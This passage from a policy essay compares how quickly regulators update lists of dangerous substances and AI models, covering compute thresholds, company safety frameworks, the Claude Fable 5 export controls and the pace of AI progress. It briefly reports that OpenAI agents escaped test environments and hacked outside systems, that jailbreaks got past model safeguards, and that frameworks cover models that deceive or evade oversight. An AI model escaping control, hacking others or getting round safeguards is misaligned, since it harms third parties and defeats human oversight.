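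Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed California's higher threshold in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed SB 53. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says more models could cross the threshold over time and describes the yearly recommendations as the law's way of addressing this. In the meantime, the revenue test exempts most small companies from the heavier duties.

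The EU has no revenue test, so it relies more on rebuttal by providers. Since the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, a provider whose model barely exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP should find rebuttal easier each year as those models improve. But each provider has to make its own case, and the Commission has to review each one.

A threshold can also become too high. Developers have learned to get more capability from the same amount of training compute, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model on several maths and coding tests. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3 with little additional training, so its total training compute was only about a third of the EU threshold. A year later, Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 beat the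 leading US models on some benchmarks. Its training compute was a little over half the EU threshold and about 6% of California's.

High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous, but some of these models also had weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models with a common technique for getting around safety training. An updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

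Longer reasoning widens the gap. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, and it often does better if the user lets it work for longer. This takes compute when the model is used, but all three laws count only training compute. A user can therefore get more out of a model than its developer's FLOP total would suggest, without changing the model's legal status.

California's legislators acknowledged this problem in the findings of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. New York's original $5 million test for distilled models would have covered some of these.

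Raising the compute threshold exempts more ordinary models but also more small, capable ones, while lowering it does the reverse. No single number can fix both problems, so the EU's combination of presumption, rebuttal and designation is the better design in principle. However, it depends on the Commission having enough staff and technical knowledge to assess individual models, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

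### Capability thresholds that companies write

A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. One of Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. That is a much lower standard of evidence than any of the chemical lists use. ECHA, for example, has to show that a substance is hazardous.

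Companies began publishing these thresholds voluntarily in 2023, in documents that SB 53 calls frontier AI frameworks. SB 53 now requires large developers to have a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines its thresholds, tests for them and responds when a model reaches one. The company chooses the thresholds, but the law defines the catastrophic risks they must address. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon, acts criminally without human oversight or escapes control. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. New York will have similar rules, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

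The EU does something similar through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Each signatory writes a framework that defines risk tiers by what a model can do and sets out safeguards for each tier. Following the Code helps signatories show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. The Commission can fine a company that breaches those duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

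The Code leaves companies less choice over which risks to examine. Every signatory must cover the same four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The requirement to cover manipulation matters because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework's risk categories three months before the Code appeared.

### How often companies have changed their thresholds

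Company frameworks change far more often than any government list of comparable importance.

| Revision | Time since the previous version | Notable change | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | 5½ months | New threshold for models that could greatly help a state's weapons programme | Higher |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | 16 months | No longer tracks persuasion; may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Lower |
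| Anthropic, version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 6 weeks | Security measures need not stop some employees who have access to the systems that run its models | Lower |

The last of these revisions came eight days before Anthropic announced the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The change may have been reasonable, since protecting a model from its own engineers is very hard. But a requirement does little to constrain a company that can relax it just before having to meet it. OpenAI also justified its change, arguing that it could deal with persuasion through its usage rules and other policies.

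SB 53 does not stop companies from weakening their safety frameworks. They must review the frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked the required safeguards. Under SB 53, California could require an explanation but could not block the change.

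### Should developers define the list?

Developers know their models best, and they can respond to a new danger before a regulator learns of it. A legislature writing its own capability thresholds would have to ask the companies what to measure. Tests also change quickly, so a threshold written into a statute could soon refer to a test that every model passes. The legislators who wrote SB 53 note that the leading companies had already adopted frameworks as an industry practice, so making them binding was easier than imposing a new system.

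The objection is that companies choose the rules for their own products. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how much discretion this gives them. OpenAI classed it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the campaign group Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

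OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes for one. OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the original wording ambiguous.

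Regardless of who was right, OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the result. A chemical company can challenge a REACH listing in court, but it cannot decide for itself what the criteria mean. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called SB 53 a low floor because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it is honest about the plan.

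Making the frameworks binding may also discourage companies from writing good ones, because precise promises are easier for the Attorney General to enforce than vague ones. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying the dangers and a minimum standard while leaving the tests to companies. The Code of Practice is closer to that than SB 53 is and would be the better model for other governments.

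### Models that never leave the company

A model can cause harm before release, especially if its developer tests it with internet access or uses it to write the company's own software. The EU rules cover this period weakly. The definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that plans to release a model still has to notify the Commission when the model reaches the threshold, but a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research could argue that the duties never apply.

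SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to deal with the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. Legislators made these summaries confidential while narrowing the bill. New York's RAISE Act will require similar summaries.

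Incident reporting requirements cover less. SB 53 originally defined critical safety incidents more broadly, but the Assembly committee notes that legislators limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company might not qualify unless it also deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

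This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and had obstructed the state's investigations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, but does not mention SB 53 among the grounds for the case.

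## Emergency action on drugs, nerve agents and AI models

Governments can change a list quickly when they want to. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned thousands of opioids three months after it told the health department of its plan. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to their list 13 months after the first proposal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got two AI models taken off the market within hours. But the drug and nerve agent bans threatened almost no lawful business, and the company that stood to lose business in the AI case had no formal chance to object first.

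| | Fentanyl-related substances | Novichok agents | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural lag | 3 months | 13 months | No public proposal |
| Effect lag | None | 6 months | None |
| Main evidence | Chemical similarity to known opioids | Two poisonings and a technical review | A reported way around Fable's safeguards |
| Public notice before it applied | 39 days | More than a year | None |
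| Who could formally object first | Nobody outside government | Any member state | Nobody |
| How long it lasted | 2 years, then extended for over 5 | No end date | 18 days |

### Temporary scheduling of fentanyl-related substances

Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Doctors use it for severe pain, such as pain from advanced cancer. Small changes to the molecule produce analogues, some weaker than fentanyl and some far stronger.

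US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Before permanently adding a drug to a schedule, officials must consider eight factors, including what scientists know about its effects and whether it causes dependence. Illicit chemists can invent a new variant of a controlled drug faster than officials can complete this review, so in 1984 Congress created a way to schedule drugs temporarily.

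Under the legal test set out in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), a temporary listing must be "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and duration, and the risk to public health. It must publish a notice, write to the health department and wait 30 days, but it need not invite public comments. The listing lasts two years, or three if DEA has started the permanent procedure. The statute bars direct court review of a temporary order, although the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge one during a criminal trial.

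DEA first used this power on fentanyl analogues one or a few at a time. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) reports eight orders covering 17 analogues since 2015. Foreign manufacturers responded to each order by altering the molecule again, much as DuPont had replaced PFOA with GenX, but faster. Meanwhile, annual deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone doubled to 20,145 in the year to January 2017.

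The order of 6 February 2018 instead described five ways of modifying the fentanyl molecule and banned every unlisted substance that results from one or more of them. A new analogue of this kind is illegal from the moment someone makes it, even if the DEA has never heard of it.

The DEA wrote to the health department on 6 November 2017, received a reply with no objections on 29 November and published its notice on 29 December. The order took effect on the day it was published. The delay in recognising the problem was much longer, since dealers in California were already selling a fentanyl analogue in 1979.

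DEA had no test results for most of the substances it banned. It reasoned that known substances with these modifications act like fentanyl, so the others probably do too. The Stockholm committee's drafters used the same kind of inference, called read-across, for brominated dioxins, but DEA did not need 30 other experts to accept it.

### From a two-year order to a permanent law

The missing evidence became a problem when the order was due to expire. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the class contains thousands of chemicals and that nobody knows what many of them do. This appears to have prevented the DEA from using its permanent scheduling procedure for the whole class.

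Congress first extended the order on 6 February 2020, the day it would have lapsed. It extended the order ten times in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Some extensions were short. The Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances* lists one that ran to 22 October 2021 and another to 28 January 2022.

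Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025, almost seven and a half years after DEA's order. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) uses the same five modifications as the order. Congress can schedule drugs by statute without going through the eight factors, so nobody had to fill the gaps in the evidence.

The most obvious criticism of the ban is that it covers substances that may be harmless or useful. GAO notes that two fentanyl analogues, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, have no potential for abuse. Both fall outside the ban, but they show that a molecule can resemble fentanyl without acting like it. R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* warns that scheduling untested substances could deprive patients of new treatments. Existing treatments, including the overdose antidote naloxone, work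 less well against these opioids than against heroin.

The ban also made the missing evidence harder to collect, because scientists need special permission to study a Schedule I drug. GAO found that DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances, but that figure leaves out anyone who was put off from applying. Some researchers also complained about how long approval took. Congress responded to this criticism in the 2025 law by setting time limits for studies that are funded by federal health, defence or veterans' agencies, or that have clearance to test an experimental drug. Researchers already registered for similar work can start these studies 30 days after notifying the government, which must give other applicants a decision within 45 days.

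It did less about wrongful inclusion. At the hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Overdose Crisis* (2021), the chair, Anna Eshoo, said over 100 civil rights groups had concerns about a class-wide ban because it would expose more people to mandatory minimum sentences. The Biden administration had proposed waiving most of these minimums, creating a quick way to remove harmless substances, and allowing courts to reduce the sentences of people convicted over them. Brett Guthrie, the senior Republican, replied that without mandatory minimums, drug cartels would have a reason to keep inventing variants. The 2025 law applies the minimums and has no quick removal route. The DEA can still remove a substance through its ordinary procedure, but a person convicted over it may be in prison during that process.

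It is hard to tell how well the ban worked. GAO found that police and customs officers came across fewer analogues that DEA had not listed individually, but did not establish why. China, a major source, introduced its own class-wide controls in May 2019, which could account for some of the drop. US courts sentenced only two people under the class-wide order in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020. The order may have deterred manufacturers, or traffickers may have been content to sell ordinary fentanyl, which most of the trafficking cases involve. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising, to more than 50,000 in the year to July 2020.

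A definition based on structure also misses dangerous drugs with a different structure, such as nitazenes, which are very potent opioids unrelated to fentanyl. The DEA has had to list nitazenes individually or in small batches.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. In March 2018 an attacker used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived. That June, two local people came into contact with more of it in a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The UK blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

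The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned Novichoks as weapons, because it prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The three schedules in its annex only list chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical or protective purposes. In 2018, Schedule 1 included no Novichoks, and the parties had not changed any of the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

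Article XV of the Convention has a simplified procedure for changing the schedules:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The organisation's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no member state objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
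4. If a state does object, all the members decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.
5. The change normally binds every member 180 days after the official notification.

An undisputed change can therefore take effect about a year after it is proposed. Countries do not need to ratify it, and they cannot opt out as they can under the Stockholm Convention.

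The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. The Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days later. Russia had made a rival proposal, and objected in April. The conference adopted both proposals, Russia's in a revised form, on 27 November, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. Without the objection, the first proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, so the dispute delayed it by about eight months.

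This was still about three times as fast as a typical Stockholm listing, mainly because no one sold Novichoks. No farmers relied on them, no factories needed time to find a substitute, and no country could ask for an exemption for a legitimate use. It was also hard for Russia to defend the agents openly while denying that it had any. The EU's ban on nudification apps had the same advantage.

The recognition lag was much longer. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, helped to reveal its existence in 1992 and published chemical structures of the agents in 2008. Some governments avoided the subject for fear of helping others to make them. The first proposal to list the agents came only after an attack, 26 years after the 1992 disclosure.

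The parties gave up very little to act quickly. They still had a technical evaluation, more than a year's notice and a chance to object, which Russia took. But one of the new entries names a single molecule instead of a family, so a close relative of that molecule might not have to be declared. Using that relative as a weapon would still be illegal.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

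The US government now has what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. It grew out of two measures taken ten days apart in June 2026.

The first was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies were then to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government would vet qualifying models for up to a month before release.

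Participation was to be voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause that rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to an analysis in Just Security, the order could not lawfully have imposed such a system anyway, because it invoked no law that would allow one.

The second measure was mandatory. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable that week as a limited version of Mythos, which only a restricted group could use because of fears about hacking, according to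 AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. Under US export rules, Commerce can use one to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something, without public notice or a comment period. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in this letter Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country.

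Commerce did not explain its security concern in the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, later said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). He said the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

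Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. They agree that someone got past a safeguard but disagree about how much it mattered, which an independent test could have helped settle. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government used no formal testing process and had no agreed threshold for danger. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little for security, because a hacker could switch to that model. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. An order against two named products, like a ban on a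 single PFAS, leaves close substitutes available.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns and working with Anthropic, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic restored the models the next day. Because there was no published threshold to meet, the company had to satisfy the department to get the controls lifted. If the order was a mistake, the government undid it in 18 days, far faster than the EU undid its faulty labelling rule for titanium dioxide, which applied for nearly four years.

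### Is using a model an export?

The letter was difficult to challenge in court because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. Challengers can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

The main legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a user of Fable never receives its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Harvard Law Review* adds that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that a technology is not released just because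 someone could potentially access it.

Commerce could reply that access lets foreign developers distil a model from its answers, which gives away much of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

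Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That would support a ban on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to prove that Anthropic's filters could not stop them, a point the two sides disputed.

The letter nevertheless changed how other companies behaved, or at least how the government dealt with them. Other developers had just seen a rival lose its best products overnight, so they had good reason to accept restrictions voluntarily. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

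### The published list that Commerce did not use

The Commerce Department also has a public list of controlled technologies, the Commerce Control List, which applies to every company that exports a listed item. Changing this list takes much longer. In November 2018 the department asked the public which emerging technologies, including AI, it should control. It did not add the weights of advanced AI models until January 2025, more than six years later, although few people were worried about large language models in 2018.

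The January 2025 entry was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted chip exports. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that California later chose. The rule exempted models weaker than the best model with publicly downloadable weights, so part of the threshold would have moved automatically as open models improved.

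Nobody saw how well this worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule "stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the administration promised a replacement but had not said what it would contain or when it would arrive. By June 2026, Commerce apparently still had no entry for model weights that it could have applied to Anthropic.

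The old entry could have stopped Anthropic from sending Fable's weights abroad, but that would not have solved the problem, because ordinary users never received the weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet. The House evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover such use.

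A regulator can act quickly by letter and then publish a general rule. In August 2022 the US Commerce Department sent "is informed" letters to the chip makers Nvidia and AMD to stop sales of their most advanced AI chips to China. That October it published a rule that applied to all companies and invited public comments on it.

The government has been less open about AI models. It reportedly finalised its framework for reviewing them in early August 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but declined to publish it. Conner noted in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Officials can update a secret threshold as fast as they like, but a developer that has not seen it cannot plan for it, and outside experts cannot point out its errors.

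## Listing times set against the pace of AI progress

The length of the software tasks that leading AI models can complete has been doubling about every five and a half months. On that trend, it would roughly triple in the nine months the EU would need to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, and grow more than 400-fold in the four years a typical listing under the Stockholm Convention takes. These figures overstate the problem, because lists cover kinds of danger, and new kinds appear much less often than new models. In the documented cases, the longest delay usually came before the procedure began, when nobody had yet proposed a listing.

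### The cases side by side

The table covers ten cases from the earlier sections. A dash means that the lag has not started or has no clear start date.

| Case | Evidence demanded | Who decides | Main objectors | Recognition lag | Procedural lag | Effect lag | What a listing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA, REACH Candidate List | Hazard | National experts unanimously, otherwise the Commission and a majority of governments | Plastics makers, in court | 23 years | 4 months | None | Duty to inform customers |
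| Tetraethyllead, REACH Annex XIV | Hazard, then volume and spread of use | Commission, after a vote by governments | – | – | 9 years 4 months from the Candidate List | 3 years | Ban without a permit |
| PFAS group, REACH Annex XVII | Unacceptable risk, plus costs and alternatives | Commission, after a vote by governments | Makers of fluoropolymers, chips and refrigerants | – | 5 years 5 months so far | 18 months proposed | Ban with exceptions |
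| Chlorpyrifos, Stockholm Convention | Likely significant harm far from the source | Consensus or a three-fourths vote | India, pesticide makers | 21 years | 4 years | 19 months | Ban with 22 exemptions |
| Chrysotile asbestos, Rotterdam Convention | Restrictions in two regions | Consensus only | Producer countries | – | 20 years so far | – | Information and consent in trade |
| Fentanyl-related substances, US | Imminent hazard, judged by chemical similarity | DEA alone | Civil rights groups, later | 38 years | 3 months | None | Criminal ban |
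| Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | Technical review after two poisonings | Approval if nobody objects, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Russia | 26 years | 13 months | 6 months | Declaration and inspection |
| New uses, AI Act Annex III | Risk at least equal to listed uses | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Governments that wanted to wait | – | Not started (about 9 months if undisputed) | – | Strict duties for high-risk systems |
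| Nudification apps, AI Act Article 5 | No fixed test | Parliament and Council, by ordinary law | Hardly anyone | 6½ years | 4½ months | 5 months | Ban |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US export controls | A reported jailbreak | Commerce Department alone | Anthropic, afterwards | – | No public proposal | None | Licence for foreign access |

Restrictions on substances other than PFAS are also slow. *EU REACH*, a campaign text in the German parliament's lobby register, puts the average time to restrict a single harmful substance at six years.

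The recognition lag can be dated in five cases. It is longer than the procedural lag in all five and exceeds 20 years in four. The start dates are debatable, since a dealer selling one fentanyl analogue in 1979 was weak grounds for banning thousands of substances. The cases are also well known, and such cases tend to be ones where a warning went unheeded for a long time. But even if every recognition lag in the table were halved, each would still be longer than the procedure that followed it.

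### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The weight of the duties a listing imposes does not by itself explain how quickly it is decided. Chrysotile's listing has stalled even though it would impose only light duties, and the bans on fentanyl-related substances and nudification apps, among the heaviest measures in the table, each took less than five months from proposal to decision.

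A better explanation for the differences in listing times combines how much a listing costs lawful businesses with how easily they or their governments can block it. There was hardly any lawful trade in Novichoks, new fentanyl analogues or nudification apps, and adding bisphenol A to the Candidate List cost its users little at first. Annex XIV and the PFAS restriction threaten many businesses at once, and a few producer countries can veto the listing of chrysotile. Anthropic had a great deal to lose but no formal chance to object beforehand.

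Waiting for scheduled meetings, which the DEA did not have to do, adds time even when everyone agrees. It accounts for most of the Stockholm Convention's median listing time of four years.

Ten cases can't establish how much each factor matters, because they are not a random sample and the factors tend to occur together. Legislators attach stricter procedures to heavier duties. The most useful evidence comes from decisions about the same chemicals under different rules, on the two REACH lists and under the Stockholm and Rotterdam treaties. These pairs support the explanation but don't show how many months a veto or a heavier duty adds.

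The pattern suggests that a disputed addition to Annex III would probably take longer than nine months but less time than a Stockholm listing. The duties are heavy and the affected users include banks, employers and insurers, which points to a slow and contested process. But no country has a veto, and additions don't have to wait for a meeting held every two years.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's time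 horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

In METR's original data, the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and estimated doubling times of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

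Training compute is growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months.

Leading models also replace each other quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models between January and 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led it for about a year, but since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder.

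Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the score of today's best open models. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

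The doubling time for task length is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

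Progress may have sped up since these trends were fitted. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but it was unsure of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

However, benchmarks may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the lengths OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Many of the uses in Annex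 III, such as assessing an asylum claim, have no answer that a computer can check, so progress there could be slower.

### How much capability grows during a procedure

If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>L/T</sup> during a procedure lasting L months. A delegated act under the AI Act takes about 9 months. With a doubling time of about 5.5 months, the quantity doubles 1.64 times in that period, growing by a factor of 3.1.

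The table repeats this calculation for three procedures, using METR's original doubling time and both of Mozilla's. It also includes training compute, which grows fivefold a year.

| Procedure | Procedural lag (L) | Task length, T = 7 months | Task length, T = 5.5 months | Task length, T = 3.9 months | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate List entry | 4.5 months | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.2× | 1.8× |
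| AI Act delegated act | 9 months | 2.4× | 3.1× | 5× | 3.3× |
| Stockholm median | 48 months | 116× | 424× | 5,070× | 625× |

Mozilla puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If the Commission had started a delegated act when Opus 4.6 was the best model available, the leading model would have had a horizon of about 37 hours by the time the act entered into force. In the time a Stockholm listing takes, the horizon would reach about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

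The Stockholm figures are mainly useful as a warning, because they assume that a trend fitted to a few years of data will hold for another four. Over that period, small changes in the doubling time, T, have large effects. For bisphenol A's 23-year recognition lag, the same formula gives a factor of about a quadrillion, which has no practical meaning. If ability at real work doubles every 11 months, half as fast as ability on the benchmark, the Stockholm factor falls from 424 to about 21 and the delegated act's from 3.1 to 1.8.

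The result also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it would rise 10.5 points in the nine months a delegated act takes and 56 points in the four years a Stockholm listing takes. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a delegated act would take a little more than one such step and a Stockholm listing seven. Seven steps is still a lot of progress, but it sounds much less dramatic than a factor of 424.

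No existing scale settles which description is right. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from METR's own tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The formula can show how far a benchmark will move while officials deliberate, but AI systems that can do tasks three times as long are not necessarily three times as dangerous.

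### New kinds of danger and higher levels of old ones

More capable AI makes a list out of date only if it creates a danger the list does not cover. An entry such as "help with biological weapons" still applies when models get better at giving that help.

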